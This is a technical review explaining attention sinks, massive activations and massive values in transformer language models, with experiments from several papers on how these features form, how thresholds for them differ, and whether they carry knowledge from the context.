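# Attention sinks, massive values and how language models use knowledge in their context

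## What are the large values in attention, and why must four kinds be kept apart?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design from 2017 whose central operation, attention, moves information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. A few of the numbers that a trained transformer computes are far larger than the rest. They occur in the attention weights, in the vectors that the model keeps for each word, and in the vectors from which it computes attention. Papers use similar names for these kinds of large values, and sometimes the same name, so readers can easily mistake a result about one kind for a result about another.

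### From tokens to attention weights

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The entries of the list are the vector's coordinates. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta that recurs in the experiments, has 32. Each layer has an attention block, the only place where information crosses from one token to another, and a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately. Neither block replaces a token's vector. Each one computes an update and adds it:

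$$\text{new vector} = \text{old vector} + \text{block}(\text{normalised old vector})$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Blocks only add to it, so an extreme number that one block writes stays until a later block cancels it, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard length before the block reads it, so a huge number in the residual stream does not reach the attention block at full size.

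Inside the attention block several attention heads work in parallel (Google's Gemma 7B has 16 in each layer). A head multiplies every token's normalised vector by three trained matrices and obtains three shorter vectors. The query expresses what to look for, the key what a query can match, and the value what the token passes on. To compare token *i* with an earlier token *j*, the head takes the dot product of the query of *i* and the key of *j*: it multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It divides this score by the square root of *d*, the number of coordinates, and the softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

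$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d})} \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The attention weight α is the share of token *i*'s attention, between 0 and 1, that goes to token *j*. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. A final matrix then maps that output back to the size of the residual stream.

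Both sums stop at *i* because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, while every later token can attend to the first. The weights sum to 1 whatever the scores are, so a head cannot give every token zero weight. The exponential also turns moderate gaps in score into large gaps in weight. Among 100 tokens, one whose score is 5 higher than the other 99 gets about 60% of the weight.

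A language model runs in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. During decoding, it generates one token at a time, comparing each new token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in the KV cache and reuses them.

The dot product described so far does not depend on the tokens' positions. Most current models add position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls a core component of modern transformers. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Because the query and key are both rotated, position affects the score only through the distance between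 the two tokens. Each pair rotates at its own speed. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard setting, in which the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and completes a circle in about six tokens, while the slowest turns by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian per token and needs some 60,000 tokens. Moving a word by one place changes a fast pair's contribution to the score a great deal and a slow pair's hardly at all, so fast pairs are good for marking position and slow pairs are better suited to matching content. RoPE does not rotate the value vectors.

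### Knowledge from the prompt and knowledge from training

A model can answer "What is the capital of the United States?" from parametric knowledge, which is information stored in its weights during training. If a prompt buries a random number in pages of filler and ends with "What is the passkey?", the model must use contextual knowledge, because the answer is only in the prompt. Both examples follow Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), whose *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* makes the most direct claim that large values and contextual knowledge are linked.

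Contextual and parametric knowledge are harder to separate in ordinary use. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) classifies each sentence of a response as contextual if it derives from the supplied text and parametric if it adds information absent from that text. This method cannot identify the source of a fact that appeared in both the supplied text and the training data. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) avoids this problem by using prompts that contradict what the model learned, so the answer shows which source the model used. Parametric knowledge in this sense can be false, such as a belief from training that Paris is the capital of Italy.

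Many tasks draw on both the prompt and what the model learned in training. Jin and colleagues classify mathematical word problems as contextual knowledge tasks, which is reasonable because the prompt supplies the numbers. But the model learned in training how to do arithmetic and complete a chain of reasoning. A lower score on these problems is therefore weaker evidence of lost contextual knowledge than a failure to repeat a passkey from the prompt.

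### Four things that are large

| Kind | What is large | Where researchers measure it | Does it depend on the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sink | The weights that one token, usually the first, receives from most later tokens | Attention weights of a head | Hardly |
| Massive activation | One coordinate of one token's vector | Residual stream | Hardly; the number is almost constant |
| Massive value | One coordinate of the queries or keys, taken over the whole sequence | Queries and keys of a head | The size varies with the text; the favoured coordinates follow from training |
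| High attention to relevant text | The weights that a passage receives while the model answers | Attention weights, averaged over the passage's tokens | Yes |

An attention sink is a token that receives much of a model's attention but carries little information. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named it in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after finding that models put heavy weight on their first tokens regardless of meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats the mismatch between attention and information as essential, so a high weight alone does not make a token a sink. Sinks have little to do with the question in the prompt, since Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) report in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that they persist when the input is a string of random tokens.

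A massive activation is a single number, identified by its token and coordinate. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a number in the residual stream as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. For a short sentence, the model has about 40,000 numbers at a given layer, and at most four are massive. These are at coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the first token and of the first full stop or line break. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so it can hardly encode what any particular text is about.

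A massive value belongs to a coordinate. For each head, Jin and colleagues take one coordinate of the query (or key), square its value at every token, add up the squares and take the root:

$$M_{h,d} = \sqrt{\sum_{s} Q_{s,h,d}^2}$$

Here *h* is the head, *d* is the coordinate, and *s* runs over the tokens. A coordinate holds a massive value if the result is more than five times the average over all coordinates of that head. Massive values occur in the same region of coordinates across heads, in queries and keys but not in value vectors.

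Under this definition, a single token could be enough to push a coordinate past the threshold. With 100 tokens, a coordinate of size 1 at every token gives a result of 10, but one that reaches 60 at a single token and stays at 1 elsewhere gives about 61. In Llama 3 8B, at least, the sink is unlikely to produce massive values in the keys this way, because Gu and colleagues measured much shorter keys at the first token than at other tokens.

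Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SelfElicit*, measure high attention to relevant text when the model is about to produce the first token of its answer. They average the attention weights over all heads in a layer and over the tokens of each sentence, then compare the sentences needed for the answer with the rest of the context. This is the only one of the four kinds whose definition refers to the question, since the question determines which sentences are relevant.

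Evidence tokens can get much more attention than the average context token and still have a small share of the total. Suppose that a sink takes 60% of the attention weight and 1,000 context tokens share the other 40%, an average of 0.04% each. A 25-token evidence sentence with six times that average per token gets 6% in all, a tenth of the sink's share, so a search for the largest attention weights would find the sink and miss the evidence.

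Sinks and massive activations often fall on the same tokens, which is the main reason people confuse them. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress either one without harming the model's predictions of text, so the two are at least separable. A token can also have a large vector in one place and small ones in another. The first token in Llama 3 8B, for example, has an exceptionally long vector in the residual stream but exceptionally short keys and values. Jin and colleagues see massive values from the first layer, whereas massive activations in Llama 2 7B first appear in the output of the second, so massive activations cannot be what produces the first layer's massive values.

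Papers use the names for these values inconsistently. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) has "Understanding Massive Activations" in its preprint subtitle and "Understanding Massive Values" in its International Conference on Machine Learning subtitle, though both versions are about the residual stream. Jin and colleagues at one point call massive activations "massive attentions". An older term, outlier feature, means a coordinate of the residual stream that is large at many tokens. Massive values show a similar pattern but occur in a different vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues found no overlap between outlier features and the coordinates of massive activations in the two Llama 2 models they checked.

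### A large weight can add very little

A head's output is the sum of value vectors multiplied by their weights, so what a token adds depends on the length of its value vector as well as its weight. For example, a head might give weight 0.9 to a token whose value vector has length 0.05, and weight 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 2. The first token adds at most 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 to the length of the output. The second has a ninth of the weight but can add up to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, more than four times as much.

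Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found this in a real model, BERT, an earlier transformer that reads text in both directions. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, they fed it 992 Wikipedia passages and compared the attention weights with the lengths of the weighted vectors that the heads add up. The separator token that BERT's input format places after each passage received very large weights but contributed little. Across heads and texts, its vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger (rank correlation −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words).

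Length is not the whole story either, because vectors can point against each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore multiply three factors:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \times \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

A token's contribution is the product of its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the value vector and the output. The value vector is taken after the head's last matrix. The contributions of all tokens sum to 1, as the weights do, but a contribution can be negative. If the two value vectors in the example point in exactly opposite directions, the output has length 0.2 − 0.045 = 0.155. The token with weight 0.1 then contributes 1.29, and the token with weight 0.9 contributes −0.29.

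To test which measure is better, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by attention weight and by contribution, then set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Zeroing the tokens with the largest contributions harmed text prediction more than zeroing those with the largest weights. They excluded sink tokens from this test, so the result applies only to ordinary tokens. They also fitted the contribution to each of its factors in Llama 3.1 8B. Attention weight alone accounted for about 8% of the variation in contribution for the first token, compared with 45% for later tokens.

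A sink can still strongly affect a head's output while passing on almost nothing about the text. When the same two researchers shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, Llama 3.1 8B got steadily worse at predicting text. A sink also limits how much weight the other tokens receive. In the example, removing the first token raises the second token's weight from 0.1 to 1 and increases the length of the output vector to 2, about ten times what it was.

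Even a large contribution shows only what entered the residual stream at one layer, and later layers may not use it. Ablation is a firmer test. Researchers remove or overwrite part of a model or its input and see which questions the model can no longer answer. They have run such tests on attention sinks, massive activations, massive values and high attention to relevant text, though the quality of the tests varies. Which of the four carries knowledge from the context?

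## Which tokens become attention sinks, and how is that measured?

Xiao and colleagues came across attention sinks in 2023 while looking for a way to let a chatbot handle text longer than any it had seen in training. The KV cache grows with every token, and the obvious way to limit it is a sliding window, which keeps the keys and values of, say, the latest 1,024 tokens and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. This worked until the window dropped the first few tokens of the text, after which the models wrote nonsense.

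The damage shows in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 5 equally likely tokens. When Llama 2 13B processed a 65,000-token book through a sliding window, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens together with the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Xiao and colleagues named this method StreamingLLM, and several models of that generation stayed stable over 4 million tokens with it. The method does not lengthen a model's memory, because it still discards everything between the first four tokens and the window.

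The model's performance does not seem to have depended on the book's particular opening words. Perplexity was 5.60 when four line breaks replaced the original four tokens. Xiao and colleagues also tried a much slower method that permanently drops the opening and recomputes the keys and values of the whole window for every new token, which gave a perplexity of 5.43. With this method, the oldest token in the window is at the start of the input, so it can presumably become the sink.

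Other models of 2023 reacted differently. These are their perplexities on a longer stretch of text, by the number of first tokens that stayed in the cache:

| First tokens kept | Llama 2 7B | MPT 7B | Pythia 12B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,360 | 460 | 21.6 | 17.9 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |

Falcon and Pythia got worse without their first token but did not collapse, and one token was enough to restore their performance. Llama 2 7B needed about four. Xiao and colleagues suspect this is because Llama 2's developers added start markers before cutting the training text into chunks, which left a more or less random token in first position. To test this, they trained models with 160 million parameters. A model trained with the same extra token at the start of every sample reached a perplexity of 18.01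 with only that token in the cache, and further tokens did not help. An ordinary model reached 18.49 with one token and 18.05 with two. The difference is in the direction they expected, but it is small.

Other researchers had seen the pattern before it was called an attention sink. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) reports that GPT-2 small sent 57% of its attention to the first token, and some heads sent more than 97%. The paper labels this "null attention" and filters it out before studying the rest. MIT HAN Lab's August 2025 account of the discovery, *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, says the present name comes from graph theory, where a sink is a node that edges enter but never leave.

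### The sink score and its thresholds

To count sinks rather than look at pictures of them, Gu and colleagues average the attention weights that a token receives within one head. For token *k* in a text of *T* tokens, the sink score is

$$s_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1} \sum_{i=k}^{T} \alpha_{ik}$$

The sum includes only the tokens that can attend to token *k*, which are *k* itself and the tokens after it. A head has a sink at the first token if the score $s_1$ exceeds 0.3, and a model's sink rate is the percentage of its heads with such a sink. On texts of 64 tokens, the rate was 99% in Llama 3 8B, 92% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in GPT-2 XL.

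Strings of random tokens lowered these rates slightly, to 91%, 90% and 70%. With strings of a single repeated token, the rate fell to zero in both Llama models but was still 62% in GPT-2 XL. In a model with RoPE, a token that attends only to copies of itself ends up with the same vector in the residual stream as the first token. Every position then looks like the first, and attention spreads over all of them. The first token therefore becomes a sink only if the model can distinguish it from the rest.

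A threshold of 0.3 is about four times the score the first of 64 tokens would get if every token divided its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to. The causal mask limits each token to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token would receive all of its own attention, half of the second's, a third of the third's, and so on, which averages 0.074. The threshold is about 19 times an equal share among all 64 tokens (1/64, or 0.016), but that comparison ignores the advantage the mask gives early tokens. With 4,000 tokens, the first token's score under equal attention would be only 0.002, so 0.3 becomes far more demanding as texts get longer. Gu and colleagues found that sink rates do fall with length, which is why they fix the length at 64. They acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold.

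Text length also affects raw percentages. The 57% for GPT-2 came from single sentences, whereas *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a first-position share of 40% in GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Longer inputs may explain part of that gap. Similarly, the 99% for Llama 3 8B is comparable to the 80% of heads that MIT HAN Lab reports for Llama 3.1 405B only if both the thresholds and the text lengths match.

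The survey by Su and colleagues has a different rule. It adds up all the attention that a token receives and calls the token a sink if the sum exceeds some multiple τ of the mean over all tokens:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} \alpha_{ij} > \tau \cdot \mu$$

The survey gives τ = 1,000 as an example, from *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The mean μ is always exactly 1, because *L* tokens each give out weights that sum to 1 and the same *L* tokens receive them. To be a sink, a token must therefore receive a total weight above 1,000. No token can receive more than *L*, so a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer has no sinks under this rule. The last 1,000 tokens of a longer text can't be sinks either, because too few tokens come after them.

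At the other end, a 2026 paper on attention attractors, tokens that may store information about the text, sets its bar at 0.03% of total attention. If the total is that of a single text, the rules ask for very different average weights at the first token:

| Rule | 64 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink score above 0.3 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 times the mean attention received | impossible | impossible | 25% |
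| 0.03% of total attention | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| *An equal share, for comparison* | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.025% |

In texts shorter than about 3,300 tokens, the lowest threshold is less than an equal share of attention, so even a token with average weight would count as a sink. In a text of 4,000 tokens, an early full stop that draws an average weight of 2% gets 80 times an equal share. It counts as a sink under the lowest threshold but not under the other two. The number of sinks reported for a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to identify them.

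*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) ranks tokens by their share of all the attention in a document, summed over heads, and correlates these rankings across 67 models and 850 documents. This is a good way to compare models, but it doesn't set a cutoff between sinks and ordinary tokens.

### Delimiters and secondary sinks

By any of these rules, the first token is the main sink in models that read from left to right, at least in texts long enough for the rule to apply. In Llama 2 7B, Xiao and colleagues saw this pattern in all but the lowest two layers, where heads mostly attend to recent tokens. The other sinks tend to be early delimiters, such as full stops and line breaks, and words with little meaning. An odd example comes from Llama 2 70B, where Sun, Chen and colleagues found heavy attention on the first token and on the token "2" in a copyright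 notice containing the year 2024. These extra sinks form in the same layer as the first-token sink, also have massive activations, and last through most of the network.

*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of sink, which it calls secondary. The researchers fed long solutions to competition mathematics problems into models from 11 families. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 looked ordinary up to layer 22. Their vectors then became several orders of magnitude longer and turned to point in nearly the same direction as the first token's, and the tokens began to draw attention as sinks do. Secondary sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers, at most about half of the network, and had lower sink scores than the first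 token. Those with longer vectors at the layer where they formed drew more attention and lasted longer.

The first token's sink score dips in the middle layers, where the secondary sinks appear, and Wong and colleagues suggest that the secondary sinks compensate for the dip. So far, the only evidence for this is that the two occur in the same layers. One could test it by weakening the first-token sink in a model and checking whether more secondary sinks form.

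Although the study covers eleven model families, secondary sinks occur mostly in one lineage. The six families that Wong and colleagues list as having them are all versions of Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek's reasoning models also have them when they derive from the larger Qwen models, but the one derived from Llama does not. Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Mathstral have none. Mathematical training seems to increase the number of secondary sinks greatly. Across 30 solutions, Qwen2 7B had 7 and Qwen2-Math 7B had 68,709. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the sinks support reasoning. They could often prevent a sink from forming by replacing the token's vector with an average one in an earlier layer, but they did not measure how this affected the model's answers, and they call the effect on generated text an open question.

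The very large counts also reflect how they searched. After a first look at the attention weights, they counted every token whose vector in the residual stream had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the first token. This criterion does not measure attention. In Qwen2.5-Math 7B it picks out 95,854 tokens, or about 3,200 per solution. If all the tokens picked out in a solution were active in the same layer, the solution's last token could give each of them at most 0.03% of its attention on average. Many of them therefore have vectors that resemble a sink's but can hardly be drawing much attention.

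### Sinks that move

Diffusion language models begin with a row of placeholder tokens and fill in the words over many steps, instead of generating text from left to right. At each step, every token can attend to every other, including later ones, so the first token has no privileged position.

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) found that diffusion models also form sinks. It studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In LLaDA 8B, sinks form on punctuation, line breaks and placeholders, stay for some steps and then move or vanish. One appeared at step 96 and was gone by step 97. Sinks in Dream 7B often start at the rightmost placeholder and move left as the text fills in, while those in MMaDA 8B mostly stay put. This paper also sets its own threshold for a sink, requiring a token's attention score to exceed the average of the other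 tokens' scores by 3, which excludes at least 96% of tokens. The printed formula compares averages that cannot exceed 1, so the 3 must be on another scale, such as sums or percentages.

Rulli and colleagues then blocked attention to the strongest sinks while the models solved grade-school word problems. With one sink blocked, Llama 3.1 8B, which writes from left to right, fell from 85% correct to 2%, while the diffusion models lost between one and three percentage points. With ten sinks blocked, Dream fell from 82% to 75%, LLaDA from 76% to 55% and MMaDA from 54% to 37%. These results probably understate somewhat how much the diffusion models depend on sinks, because the researchers chose which tokens to block from the attention weights of the previous step. If a sink had moved since then, they blocked a token that was no longer a sink. The gap with one sink blocked is still large, which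 suggests that dependence on a sink is a feature of left-to-right models more than of attention itself.

### Empty by definition

Su and colleagues' survey includes low information content in its definition of a sink, but its formula measures only attention. They judge information by token type, listing start markers, delimiters, words with weak meaning and, in image models, background patches. If a full stop drew a third of a head's attention but held a summary of the preceding sentence, it would not be a sink under this definition. The claim that sinks carry little information is therefore true by definition, and is not evidence about what full stops carry.

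Judging from a token's type whether it is informative is also risky. Wong and colleagues describe secondary sinks as semantically uninformative tokens, yet about a third of these sinks in Qwen3 14B are the digits 0, 1, 2 and 9. The texts were solutions to mathematics problems, in which a digit may well be part of the answer. Similarly, the placeholders in diffusion models contain no word, but the model uses their vectors to work out which word to put there.

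The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so, as Gu and colleagues point out, its vectors depend only on its own identity. If every input opens with the same start marker, that marker's key and value are the same for every text and cannot hold any contextual knowledge. This argument does not extend to later sinks, because they can attend to the tokens before them, which number ten words for a full stop after the tenth word and 2,767 tokens for a secondary sink at position 2,768.

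A fair test of whether those tokens store any of it would select tokens only by the attention they receive, then change what they hold and check whether the model can still answer questions about the text. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks*, leave the question open, asking whether sinks fall on meaningful boundaries and divide a text into segments that help a model reason.

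## How does a model build a sink?

In most current models, the first token becomes a sink in four steps, all in the early layers. The token can attend only to itself, so its vector comes to differ from the others. This difference causes a feed-forward block to write massive activations into a few of the vector's coordinates. Normalisation then shrinks the other coordinates, so the vector points in nearly the same direction in every text. In many heads, the key computed from that direction matches almost any query better than ordinary keys do. Experiments on particular models support each step, but GPT-2 forms sinks differently, and some models form them without massive activations.

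### How the first token stands out

RoPE gives each position its own rotation, but it probably isn't what creates the sink. In 2026 tests on Qwen3 8B, the sink stayed where it was when the first token received a later token's RoPE position, and also when a later token received the first position. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, used texts without a start marker and rotated the first token's key as if it stood at a random later position. The sink rate went from 93.1% to 92.7% in Llama 2 7B and from 82% to 79% in Qwen2 7B, and it did not fall substantially in any of the five models. They changed only the key, so this does not rule out every influence of RoPE, but Gu and colleagues also found sinks in models with no position encoding.

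Which token comes first usually matters little. Another test on Qwen3 8B put each token in the vocabulary at the start of 32 texts of 512 tokens. Almost all of these tokens received an average attention weight of about 0.56, though a few received much more or much less. Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked for massive activations in a similar way in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, more than 98% of the vocabulary developed them in first position. Most exceptions were rare characters whose vectors had hardly changed from their initial values during training.

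A model can also learn to use a particular token as its sink. In Mistral 7B, 98% of heads have a sink at the first token when the input begins with a start marker, but only 3% do without the marker. When Kiya and colleagues moved the marker to position 16, 64% of heads had a sink there and 17% still had one at the first position.

For the other models, the best explanation is the causal mask. A later token's attention output mixes the value vectors of several tokens, while the first token's output contains only its own. Kiya and colleagues imitated this by forcing token 16 to give all its attention to itself in every layer:

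| Model | Heads with a sink at token 16, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 4% | 15% |

In Qwen3 8B, doing this in the first two layers was enough to make a later token receive about as much attention as the first token.

When a token attends only to itself, its attention is concentrated and its value vector stays unmixed. Kiya and colleagues separated these two effects with strings of one repeated token, where attention spreads over many positions but mixing the value vectors changes nothing because they are all the same. In Llama 3.2 3B, massive activations appeared at every position. When the researchers inserted a different token at position 2 or 3, only the tokens before it kept their massive activations. The unmixed value vector therefore seems to be the signal for massive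 activations, at least in three of the five models. In Mistral and Pythia, the effect was weaker and depended on which tokens the researchers chose.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, explain how a later block could detect an unmixed value. Averaging pulls vectors towards their common mean: an equal average of ten unrelated vectors has a tenth of the variance of a single one. In Llama 2 7B, they found that the variance was exceptionally high at the first token and dropped sharply after it. They then pushed the attention output *o* of the token at index 10 away from the mean value vector μ:

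$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

As λ grew, the token became a sink. Multiplying the whole output by λ did not have this effect, so a longer vector is not enough to create a sink. Variance is measured across many texts, but a model processes one text at a time, so a block presumably reacts to the distance from the mean instead.

Delimiters may become sinks in a similar way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in many early-layer heads, full stops and line breaks attend heavily to themselves, whatever comes before them. Such a delimiter would take in little of the preceding text before its massive activations form, even though the causal mask allows it to. Kiya and colleagues did not test whether naturally occurring later sinks arise from unmixed values.

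### How a feed-forward block writes a massive activation

The feed-forward block in Llama-style models computes

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

where *h* is the token's normalised vector. The first two matrices each produce one number for every hidden unit, of which there are several thousand. SiLU is a function that pushes negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The block multiplies the two numbers for each unit (the symbol ⊙) and maps the products back to the residual stream. Both numbers grow with the input, so their product can grow with its square.

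In Llama 2 7B, according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the output at each coordinate *k* that holds massive activations is roughly

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

Here *s* is a direction that all these coordinates share, and λ is an exceptionally large constant for each coordinate. Only a token whose vector lines up with *s* therefore produces massive activations, and it produces them in all these coordinates at once, in nearly fixed proportions. The block that does this is in the second of 32 layers in Llama 2 7B and the seventh of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Near the end of the network, other blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of the opposite sign.

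Li, Jiang and colleagues traced much of this in Llama 2 7B to a single hidden unit, number 7890. It responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to later ones. Its few large outgoing weights include one to coordinate 2533, where this model has massive activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found the same unit and one other using a different calculation.

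Mao and colleagues also propose a simpler trigger. In each of six models, they identify one coordinate of the block's input as the switch for massive activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, it is coordinate 894. For one string of five random tokens, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. If the block's output were exactly proportional to the square of this value, the output at the first token would be about 73 times the next largest. They also fed the block random vectors. Massive activations appeared when the largest number was at coordinate 894, but not when it was at either of two other coordinates.

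Sun, Canziani and colleagues derive the square by assuming that SiLU leaves its input unchanged for these tokens. Mao and colleagues found this approximately true in only one of their six models, Llama 2 7B, but their own derivation, which doesn't need the assumption, also yields a square for large inputs. Large activations can also form without this type of block. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with a single linear layer or extra attention in its place, the largest activations still reached 688 and 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard design. In the modified models, the activations grew over several layers instead of in one step.

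### From a massive activation to a sink

The next attention block reads the vector only after normalisation, which (leaving out a learned scale) is

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where *d* is the number of coordinates, 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. The two massive activations at its first token average about 2,557 and −1,507, so the vector's length is about 2,970. Normalisation multiplies everything by 64/2,970, or 0.022. The massive activations become 55 and −32, and a coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.004. In an ordinary token, normalised coordinates have a typical size of 1. Anything the first token's vector still holds about its own meaning is therefore nearly invisible to the attention block.

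Different sink tokens also become almost identical. Sun, Chen and colleagues give an example from Llama 2 7B in which the four massive activations have sizes 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The ratio is 1.69 between the first two and 1.68 between the last two. If one pair belongs to the first token and the other to a delimiter, as the fixed proportions suggest, normalisation gives the two tokens nearly the same vector, even though one pair is about three times as large as the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 between such tokens once the massive activations had formed.

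A nearly constant vector produces a nearly constant key. The sink's key must score higher than the other keys, but its score can be small. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, scores between ordinary tokens were often negative while scores for the sink were slightly positive, and the softmax magnifies this gap. This also explains how a first token with an exceptionally short key can be a sink, since the key's direction determines whether its score is above or below the rest.

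Only some heads have a sink. In those heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink's key than to other keys. In the other heads they don't, and attention follows the content of the text. To form a sink, a head also needs enough coordinates to separate the sink's key from the other keys. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 8 coordinates per head, 4% of heads had a sink, compared with 46% at the usual 128.

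### Editing a trained model

Mao and colleagues tested the link between the trigger and the sink directly. They fed ten sentences into Llama 3.2 1B and overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token just before the feed-forward block that writes the massive activations. In the next layer, the first token's sink score, averaged over heads, fell from 0.89 to 0.46, so changing one number in one token's vector can remove about half of the attention that the sink receives.

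The sink score stayed near 0.89 for every setting of the coordinate from −2.5 upwards and fell to 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. Setting the coordinate to zero, which is within the range of ordinary tokens, left the sink intact, so the first token evidently does not need its usual high value to keep the sink. This fits poorly with the claim that a single coordinate controls massive activations. Strongly negative values weakened the sink, but 0.46 is still well above an equal share, which would be about 0.26 in a sentence of 12 tokens. The researchers did not report the effect on later layers or on the model's answers.

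Sun, Chen and colleagues edited massive activations in the 2024 paper that named them. Setting the four in Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five sets of questions from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of medium-sized activations did no harm. When they instead replaced the massive activations with their averages over 100 other texts, accuracy was 68.9%, the same as in the unedited model. The activations therefore have to be large, but can be the same for every text. One of the five sets, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage, so this is evidence that massive activations don't store knowledge from the context.

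Removing massive activations does not always remove the sink. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li Hengyu (2026) overwrote the three coordinates with the largest activations at every layer boundary with either zero or the layer's median value. Average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama 3 8B, but went from 0.547 to 0.550 in GPT-2 and from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia 410M. All three models became drastically worse at prediction, and in GPT-2 and Pythia this cannot be due to losing the sink, because the sink remained. Li attributes the difference between the models to their normalisation and use of RoPE, but this explanation is tentative because the experiment used only one Llama model and eight texts.

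### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector before the first layer, instead of using RoPE. It also adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query, so each attention score contains a term that depends only on the token receiving attention. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that this term is unusually large for the first token. The first layer's feed-forward block turns the first position vector into massive activations in a few coordinates. The key matrices map those coordinates onto the direction of the query bias, which raises the first token's score for every query.

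They tested each part on 300 texts of 40 tokens, from ordinary language, mathematics and code. The numbers are the average attention that tokens in the second half of a text give to the first token:

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
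| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three largest coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |
| Swap the unprocessed position vectors of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.557 |
| Blank out the first token's word vector | 0.561 |

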